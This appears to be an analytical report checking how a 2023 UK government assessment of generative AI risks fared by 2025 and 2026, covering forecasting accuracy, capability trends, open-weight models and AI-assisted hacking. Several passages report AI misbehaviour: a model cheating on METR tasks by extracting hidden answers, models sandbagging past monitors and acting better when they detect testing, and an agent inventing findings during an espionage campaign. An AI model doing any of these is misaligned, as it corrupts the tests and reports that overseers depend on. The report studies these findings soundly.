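Mandel and Barnes compared analysts' forecasts covering up to six months with those covering six months to about a year, and found no significant difference in how well the analysts separated events that happened from events that did not. Across both groups, 94% of forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes had thought longer periods might be easier to forecast, because a predicted event has more time to occur. The forecasts were about geopolitics, where situations often change slowly, so the result may not apply to a technology that changes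 within months.

Tetlock and his colleagues studied much longer periods. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also judged whether certain borders would change. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Scores worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

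Tetlock and colleagues reject his earlier work's reputation for proving that forecasts beyond three to five years are futile, because that work presented no data on the question. Good evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments on both sides rely on anecdotes, and that a proper experiment with ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years.

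Public forecasting websites provide larger samples. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. Taken at face value, the longest forecasts were the most accurate, which is puzzling. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 both for predictions less than a year ahead and for those one to three years ahead, and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead.

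In data from the forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus, niplav found that long-range questions as a group received more accurate forecasts, even though forecasts made long before an outcome were generally less accurate than those made closer to it. This is probably because people ask different questions about the distant future, and many of them are easier. A short deadline should therefore make forecasts on any given question more accurate, but a document full of short-term forecasts need not be more accurate than one full of long-term forecasts.

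AI has been especially hard to forecast. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including some questions that it could check within about three years. Some participants were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

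This is the best support for the drafters' decision, since it shows how quickly forecasts about AI can fail. It also shows that a horizon of two or three years did not guarantee accuracy. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute puts this down partly to the number of questions about rare events and slow trends. Even so, extending the recent trend would have been a sensible starting point for a short-term assessment.

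### What a short horizon costs

An assessment that stops at 2025 can miss risks that build slowly. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for an initial artificial general intelligence that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and several people at leading AI companies thought some form of it possible within 5 to 10 years. A 2025 deadline excludes nearly all of that range. The drafters acknowledged the problem for converging technologies, such as AI combined with biotechnology, when they judged that the added risk would likely be felt "beyond 2025", but they didn't describe that risk or say when it might arrive. Some dangers of 2030 needed attention in 2023 because governments can take years to pass laws or build expertise.

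Judgements with a near deadline also go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, measures the length of the hacking-related tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold during 2025. Two newer models then substantially exceeded the trend. A judgement about hacking that was right on 1 January 2025 could therefore be a poor guide a year later.

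The assessment contains no warning about when to stop relying on it, and its web page could mislead readers about the date. The page is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", a few days after the 18 months from publication ended. A reader who mistook this for a revision date would think that "the next 18 months" ran until October 2026.

### The cyber centre's stated assumption

The NCSC dealt with this problem more openly in January 2024, stating that its two-year forecast assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It said the assumption needed to stay under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malware and of attacks on software flaws that have no fix yet.

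When a forecast states an assumption explicitly, readers can discard the forecast before its deadline if the assumption fails. The assessment offered nothing so specific. It predicted surprises but did not explain which ones would undermine which judgements.

The assumption also leaves one of the largest uncertainties out of the forecast. NCSC gave no probability for it, so a reader cannot work out the overall chance of a severe outcome. NCSC also did not say what would count as a "significant breakthrough". If hacking had advanced much faster than expected, its analysts could have said that the assumption had failed and the forecast no longer applied, and nobody could have checked whether they were right.

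The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025, eight months before the two years were up. It replaces the assumption with the statement "Technical surprise is likely."

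## Was it right about the pace of AI, open models and surprises?

The assessment's warnings about hackers, fraudsters and terrorists depended on how capable AI would be by 2025 and who would control it. AI kept improving, and open-weight models did not overtake the best commercial ones, although a Chinese model came close in January 2025. The claims about government insight and unanticipated risks also came true, but they were almost certain to.

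### Did progress slow?

The drafters thought it "unlikely" (25–35%) that the pace of development would slow in the period to 2025. They did not explain how to measure pace, but researchers later developed two measures that allow a fair test.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary, but the index puts models from different years on the same scale.

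METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project five hours. This does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours.

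| Date | Highest score on Epoch's index | Time horizon on software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 126 (GPT-4) | Well under an hour |
| End of 2024 | 143 (o1) | Roughly 40 to 80 minutes |
| End of 2025 | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | 162 (Claude Fable 5, June) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, November) |

The first time horizon is based on tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. The five-hour figure, the longest METR had measured as of the start of 2026, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The figure for the end of 2024 is an estimate, calculated back from the five-hour figure by assuming that horizons doubled roughly every four to six months. The last figure comes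 from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) and is only roughly comparable because it is based on a newer set of tasks.

Progress had not slowed by either deadline. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose 16 points in the 14 months to the end of 2024. At the earlier pace, which Epoch puts at about 8 points a year, it would have risen about 9, though Epoch's scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

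The record barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, and anyone who checked the judgement that winter might have concluded that it was failing. The record then rose 16 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025, so progress in 2025 did slow a little from the year before. But the drafters were writing about the pace of 2023, and progress in 2025 was faster than that.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress, including these two. Three had sped up, while the fourth had risen at a steady rate on a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. However, the three that sped up are concentrated in maths and programming, where companies have worked hardest to improve their models, so the acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work.

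Time horizons may even understate progress in 2025. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress in 2025 was in the range above 30 minutes.

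The pace continued to surprise people who study it closely. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that AI models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided the forecast had been much too low.

The lack of agreed ways to measure AI, which worried the drafters, has become a more serious problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

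### Reasoning models and agents

The assessment predicted "higher performing, larger LLMs" and judged it almost certain that developers would release larger models, which they did. A chart in the assessment showed the computing power used for training rising steeply since 2010. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with nearly twice as much computing power as GPT-4, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with about 18 times as much as GPT-4.

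But size was not the main source of the gains. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on Epoch's index, 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. o1 scored higher because it was a reasoning model. To train such a model, developers give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths questions and coding tasks. The model makes many attempts, writing out its working, and the training strengthens the approaches that lead to correct answers. Once trained, it can use more computing power on a hard question by working through more steps before it answers.

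The clearest comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its reasoning model R1 on its ordinary model V3 and released them less than a month apart. R1 scored 140 and V3 scored 133, although Epoch estimates that R1 took only about 6% more computing power to train. Epoch also found that the top score among leading models rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without them. It cannot attribute the whole difference to reasoning, because developers changed several things at about the same time.

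Agents brought further gains. An agent is a model inside a program, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. The model can then run code and try to fix it if it fails. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success rates on a standard set of software problems by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold.

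The assessment correctly predicted that progress would stay fast, but much of that progress came from methods it did not describe. It mentions neither reasoning models nor agents. The omission of agents matters for its other judgements, because an agent can carry out parts of an attack itself instead of only advising the attacker, as a chatbot does.

### Did better models bring better applications?

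The assessment said it was "unclear" how far larger models would lead to significantly better practical applications by 2025. This expression of doubt can't be proved wrong, but it was reasonable, and the doubt lasted well into 2025.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two studies of how AI affects software developers' speed. In the first, models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, even though the models did well on coding benchmarks. In the second, newer models sped developers up considerably. The second result probably understates the speedup, because some developers refused to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. A sceptic could still have argued on 1 January 2025 that better test scores had not made skilled programmers faster, but that was much harder to maintain a year later.

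Benchmarks can still exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, but ordinary work often depends on other people and on knowledge of what came before. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with new results from METR, whose tests now included some that call for more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

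### Open-weight models and DeepSeek R1

The drafters judged it "highly unlikely" (10–20%) that open-weight models would be more capable than leading commercial ones by 2025. Epoch measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model available on a given day and counting the time since it would last have matched the best model in the world.

Epoch's scores are uncertain, so the result depends on what counts as a match. Its main test accepts an open-weight model that comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations using resampled data. On that test the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. A stricter test requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, and raises the 2026 figure to six months. Applying the stricter test to Epoch's published scores gives these results for the dates that matter here:

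| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | o1 (143) | 10 | Almost 4 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (140) | o1 (143) | 3 | About 1 month |
| 31 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155) | 9 | About 8 months |

The eight-month lag at the end of 2025 depends on a small difference in scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only about a point below the model that held the record until August, so the looser test would probably reduce the lag to about five months. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar range for late 2025, with four months on a general index and up to eight on METR's time horizons.

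DeepSeek R1 is the hard case. On the day it was released, only o1 scored higher on Epoch's index. R1 was ahead of every model from Anthropic and Google, and it was free to download. Overtaking the "leading commercial frontier models" naturally means taking the lead, which R1 did not do. The drafters used the plural, though, so someone could argue that R1 did overtake most of them. R1 also came 19 days too late to count if the deadline was 1 January 2025. By the end of that year, the closed models were well ahead again.

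The judgement was therefore correct on either date. R1 also shows that avoiding "remote chance" was sensible, because a 10–20% risk should occasionally produce a near miss.

Correcting for known weaknesses in the measurements would mostly support the same verdict, because the true gap between open and closed models is probably wider than Epoch's index suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, possibly because developers tune open models to the public tests. Closed companies also sometimes hold back their best models, so Epoch cannot score them.

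Estimates of the lag in hacking ability in 2026 are similar. The UK institute estimates four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates six to seven. Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare before the abilities of closed models appear in open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

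### Private firms and government insight

The assessment stated without hedging that private companies would remain the key actors in frontier AI, and that researchers, money, hardware and data would stay concentrated in them. There were good grounds for this, since a UK Government chart showed that companies had built 20 of the 21 notable AI systems of 2022, and that universities working alone had built none. Every model that set a record on Epoch's index between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

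R1 fits this judgement because its developer, DeepSeek, is also a private company. But R1 did show that a company outside the leading American group could get close to the frontier at modest cost. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The race also intensified, as the drafters had been almost certain it would. After GPT-4 in March 2023, no model set a new record on the index for the rest of that year, but six did in 2024 and seven in 2025.

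The assessment also judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that governments would lack full insight into private-sector progress. Britain later gained far more insight. The UK AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023, within weeks of the assessment, and had studied more than 30 by late 2025. Companies gave it access to some models before release, and to some versions with different safeguards from those the public would get.

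Even with that access, the institute often could not fine-tune the models, and it did not always give them as much computing power as they could use, so it warned that it might be underestimating their abilities. It also had to rely on Epoch's outside estimates of the scale of some company models when it studied whether larger models were more persuasive.

Independent evaluators have faced similar restrictions. For its 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

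The judgement was correct at both deadlines. But "full insight" is such a high standard that no government was likely to meet it. It would have been more useful to forecast what governments would be able to see, for instance by estimating the chance that by 2025 Britain would be testing leading models before their release.

### Converging technologies

The drafters saw a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that by 2025 generative AI would speed up progress in some of the technologies it converges with. They named quantum computing, novel materials, telecommunications and biotechnology.

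The evidence is best for biotechnology. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could design plasmids, small circles of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. This requires finding the right DNA sequences in databases and assembling them in the correct order. By 2025 models could find the sequences from general instructions that did not name them, but they struggled to complete a design, often because they put the pieces in the wrong order. The institute still thought AI assistance might cut the work from weeks to days. In late 2024 models also began writing workable laboratory instructions, in seconds rather than the hours an expert would need.

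These results show that AI could speed up some steps in biological research, but not that biotechnology as a whole advanced faster. The drafters required only that AI accelerate "some" technologies and set no minimum, so the judgement can reasonably be counted as having come true by the end of 2025. It is doubtful that it had come true by 1 January 2025, when much of the evidence was only weeks old.

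A more striking example came after the deadline, in 2026, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. This fits the assessment's judgement that much of the effect of convergence would come later, although that judgement was about risk rather than scientific progress.

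### Were there unanticipated risks?

The drafters were almost certain that unanticipated risks would emerge, and by the end of 2025 several harms they had not mentioned were well documented.

The most serious involved people's relationships with chatbots. In the United States, parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their teenage children's suicides. In 2025, doctors and journalists described users whose delusions had worsened during long conversations with chatbots. These cases do not show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

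Emotional use of AI had become common. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, the UK AI Security Institute found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. It also studied an online forum for Character.AI users during an outage in June 2025. Posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. These were self-selected users of one service, but their reactions suggest that some people had come to depend on it. The assessment covered dependence on AI only as a supply-chain problem for organisations.

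It also did not mention that models might mislead the people testing them. The institute found that models could deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no sign of a model planning to do so unprompted, although in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and acted differently. By early 2026 METR was reporting that AI systems typically detected when they were being tested and behaved better as a result. This makes safety tests less reliable, including those that governments use to learn about the companies' work.

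Whether these risks were "unanticipated" depends on whose expectations count. The assessment did not include these harms, but people had already thought of each of them. People confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, in the 1960s, so emotional attachment was not a new idea. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might deceive, and Sunak spoke about losing control of AI in the week the assessment came out. The assessment itself listed risks from the "lack of predictability of AI systems" among the surprises to expect.

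Reasoning models are a better example of the "technological surprise" that the drafters also warned about. Few people outside AI companies expected a new training method to speed up progress so sharply within a year.

Disproving the claim about unanticipated risks would have required showing that a technology used by hundreds of millions of people had caused no unexpected harm in more than two years. The assessment also covered only "key risks", so there was no complete list of expected harms to check against. A testable version might have estimated the probability that a harm outside the six listed categories would lead to a new law or an official inquiry by the end of 2025. A minister could have used that estimate to decide how much money and staff to hold in reserve.

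## Was it right that AI would speed up hacking but not fully automate it?

By both deadlines, attackers were using AI to work faster and reach more victims, but no publicly known attack had run from start to finish without human decisions. The assessment was therefore right on both points, though by the end of 2025 it was only narrowly right on the second. In September 2025, a Chinese state group used an AI agent to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Seven months later, a model took over an entire simulated company network on its own.

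### The claims and how they fared

UK Government made seven separate claims about hacking in the assessment, and they varied greatly in strength.

| Claim | Strength | 1 January 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions faster, larger and more effective, through tailored phishing or replicated malware | "Can be used" | Correct | Correct |
| Criminal use makes ransomware and data theft more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Unclear | Probably correct, but the size of the effect is unknown |
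| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks once beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | Probably correct | Correct |
| Experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection are "significantly less mature" | Statement about 2023 | Still broadly true | Out of date for finding flaws |
| Criminals create novel malware | "Less likely" | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen | Did not happen |
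| AI improves digital defences | "Will" | Correct in a few early cases | Correct |

The claim about phishing (messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password) was the easiest to confirm, since "can be used" only requires someone to show that it works. The remark about immature experiments is the only apparent reason for the judgement on full automation, so it matters how long it stayed true, even though it was not a forecast.

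### Three forecasts from the National Cyber Security Centre

In January 2024, three months after the assessment, NCSC examined the same topic in more detail. It divided an attack into stages and estimated how much uplift, or extra ability, AI would give three groups of attackers over the next two years.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire and activists |
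|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through the network once inside | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

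On this scale, plain "uplift" falls between "moderate uplift" and "significant uplift". The ratings measure improvement, so a novice with significant uplift could still be far less dangerous than a state with very little.

NCSC expected AI to help most at the beginning and end of an attack, when attackers deceive people to get in and sort through what they have stolen. It expected the work in between to still need human experts. NCSC wrote that it was highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would gain any uplift in writing malware, finding software flaws and moving through networks, but its table showed a moderate uplift in malware for novices, and the table turned out to be more accurate.

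NCSC also thought that a shortage of good training data would hold attackers back. In the main cases of 2025, however, attackers used commercial models that others had trained. NCSC had allowed for this, judging it a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

By May 2025, NCSC considered AI-assisted research into software flaws the most significant development in the field. It judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027, because skilled attackers would still be needed. This judgement is narrower than the assessment's because it covers only advanced attacks, which excludes an automated attack on an easy target.

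NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* followed in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028, as does the centre's annual review, published on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported the review's judgement that attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The centre also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in hacking by 2028.

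| | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| General effect | More attacks, with greater impact (almost certain) | More frequent and intense threats (almost certain) | Faster, larger and more efficient operations (highly likely) |
| Software flaws | AI makes existing techniques more efficient (likely), but experts are still needed | The most significant AI development in hacking (highly likely) | Attackers exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure at scale (likely) |
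| Most advanced uses | Unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure (highly likely) |

The general effect for 2026 comes from a chapter of the review, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). In it, the NCSC also judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. The judgement on old technology comes from a speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

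Over the three forecasts, the centre moved from estimating how much AI would help attackers to predicting particular events, such as a ransomware attack on a power company with AI-powered malware. Such an attack either happens or does not, although "by 2028" is as ambiguous as "by 2025" was. But in the 2026 review, the centre still expected attackers to use AI more to scale up existing tactics than to find brand new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

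The press changed the probabilities. ABC News carried an agency story that had "likely" in place of "highly likely", under a headline that Britain "will" face AI attacks on its infrastructure. The Straits Times' headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), is also stronger than "likely".

### Attackers' use of AI before 2025

The evidence from 2024 shows attackers using AI as an assistant. In February, Microsoft and OpenAI described how groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and basic coding. The companies had not seen any particularly new kind of attack. Google's Threat Intelligence Group similarly found in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that attackers who used its Gemini model had become more productive but had not yet developed novel capabilities.

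The claim about phishing already had good experimental support. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. Among recipients of generic phishing emails, 12% clicked a link. The share was 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, and also 54% for emails by human experts. With only about 25 people in each group, the equal results could be due to chance, but the gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to dismiss. The AI system needed much less labour than the experts, which would let criminals tailor messages to thousands of people.

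It is harder to show that AI made ransomware more common. NCSC (2024) said in its annual review that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but attacks also rise and fall for other reasons, such as police action and rivalry between gangs.

The ransomware group FunkSec is the best early example of unskilled attackers gaining new abilities. The Israeli security company Check Point reported in January 2025 that the group had claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. Its members seemed inexperienced and had probably used AI to write their tools. But they had recycled some of their "stolen" data from older leaks, so they were less successful than they claimed. This evidence is enough to call the judgement probably correct by 1 January 2025, but not to justify 95% confidence in hindsight.

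AI's ability to find software flaws had also matured somewhat. In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. This was one flaw, found by a well-funded team of experts, so the assessment's description still broadly fitted what attackers could do.

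### Criminals and their tools in 2025

During 2025, some attackers began using AI agents to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. The agent helped break into networks, chose which data to take, and analysed victims' finances to set ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

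This is strong evidence that AI could increase the scale of data theft, because one person did work that might otherwise have needed a team. It also shows that the least accurate part of NCSC's January 2024 table was its expectation that AI would give attackers almost no help in moving through a network. That expectation was reasonable for the chatbots of the time but not for agents.

The same report describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not write the difficult parts unaided. Customers could use it with even less skill. This is almost exactly what the drafters meant by less sophisticated actors conducting "previously unattainable attacks". Together with the extortion case, it shows that their judgement had proved correct by the end of 2025.

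This case does not refute the claim about novel malware, because the seller's products combined known methods. The assessment did not define "novel". If any newly written program counts, criminals were producing novel malware with AI well before the deadline, but they had also been doing so without AI for decades. A more useful definition would count only malware that does something earlier malware could not.

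Malware that queries a language model while it runs comes closest to meeting that definition. It can get new instructions to suit the computer it is on, instead of relying only on those its author wrote in advance. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team disclosed an example aimed at Ukrainian officials and linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. Google later described this as the first such malware it had seen in a live operation. Google also found an experimental program designed to avoid detection by using a model to rewrite its own code, but it could not yet compromise a victim's network.

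The assessment's claim covered only criminals, so the Russian case does not count against it. But the case does show that excluding hostile states left a large gap in the assessment. State groups were the most likely to try new techniques first, as the NCSC recognised in January 2024.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The judgement on full automation faced its most serious test in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a system around Claude Code and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

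Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, from examining targets to sorting stolen data. People still chose the targets and set up the system. They also stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve moving from investigating a target to attacking it and to decide what data to take.

The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

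The campaign supports the claims about speed and scale. The system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which human hackers could not match. The campaign was not fully automated, but by the end of 2025 the human work had shrunk to a few decisions and some checking.

### Do companies overstate how much AI does?

Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate, because it sells the model and the story makes its product look powerful and its security staff look vigilant. The report contains no technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), outside researchers pointed to the low success rate and compared AI to established hacking toolkits, which made attackers more efficient without transforming what they could do.

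The 80–90% figure is also a poor measure of how much an attack depends on people, because it is a share of the work, and most of the work in a hacking operation is repetitive. An attack can still depend on a person who makes only one decision in a hundred, if it would fail without that decision.

Some claims about AI hacking have been wrong. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, which no criminal had used.

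None of this weakens the case that the assessment was right about full automation. If Anthropic overstated the AI's share of the work, the campaign was even further from full automation. The objection matters more for the claims about speed and scale, but the phishing experiment and later NCSC reports also support those.

A more serious problem in the opposite direction is that AI companies can see only what happens on their own services. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no record with any company, so a fully automated attack could have happened in 2025 without anyone reporting it. Tests of the leading models are the best check on this, because an attacker with a weaker model is unlikely to have done what the best ones could not.

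### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute began by testing models on single, self-contained tasks. It reported that models tested by late 2025 could complete half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

A real attack requires many such tasks in the right order, and one failure can end it. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers tested seven models on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert more than a working day. With the same amount of computation, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on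 average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. No model finished the attack, and the best single attempt, which used more computation, reached step 22.

Other researchers got further by giving models more help. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer, Lucas and colleagues found that popular models mostly failed when they had to write every command themselves. The researchers then added a program that turned a model's general orders into working commands, and with it models carried out multistage attacks in nine out of ten simulated networks. The models could plan an attack but were much worse at executing it. Since human experts had built the program that handled execution, it is debatable whether AI had automated the whole job.

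In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though the network was small and weakly defended.

In December, two OpenAI models passed a much harder test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research to get there. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

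The conditions still favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. NCSC nevertheless called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats progress in frontier models as a change in the risk every organisation faces.

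### What would count as full automation?

The assessment did not define "fully automate computer hacking". Full automation by generative AI should mean that the AI makes the decisions a human hacker would otherwise make. Breaking into computers without help is not enough, because self-spreading worms have done that since 1988. They repeat a fixed method and fail wherever it does not work.

Full automation in the weak sense means that a person chooses a target and gives the order, and AI then completes every stage of the intrusion without further human decisions. One success against a poorly defended network would be enough. The strong sense requires AI to do this reliably against well-defended organisations, even when defenders respond, so that an attacker no longer needs skilled hackers.

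| Sense | Where | 1 January 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Simulated network | Not shown | Only with specially built help | Yes |
| Weak | Real attack | No known case | No known case, but one came close | No confirmed case by an attacker |
| Strong | Simulated network | No | No | Not shown, since nobody was defending |
| Strong | Real attack | No | No | No known case |

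The judgement was therefore correct about real attacks, in either sense and on either date. Simulated attacks don't count against it because they harm nobody, and the assessment was about threats to the public. Someone who counts laboratory results and ignores the specially built help could still argue that weak automation had arrived during 2025.

Whether 25–35% was a sensible probability depends more on which meaning is used. The wording suggests the strong sense, because "computer hacking" is a whole activity and a single successful attack would not automate it. Strong automation had still not appeared a year after the later deadline, so a chance of roughly one in three looks too high. For the weak sense, the estimate looks good, because the September 2025 campaign still needed a few human decisions per target and the first unaided success on the institute's network came less than four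 months after the end of 2025.

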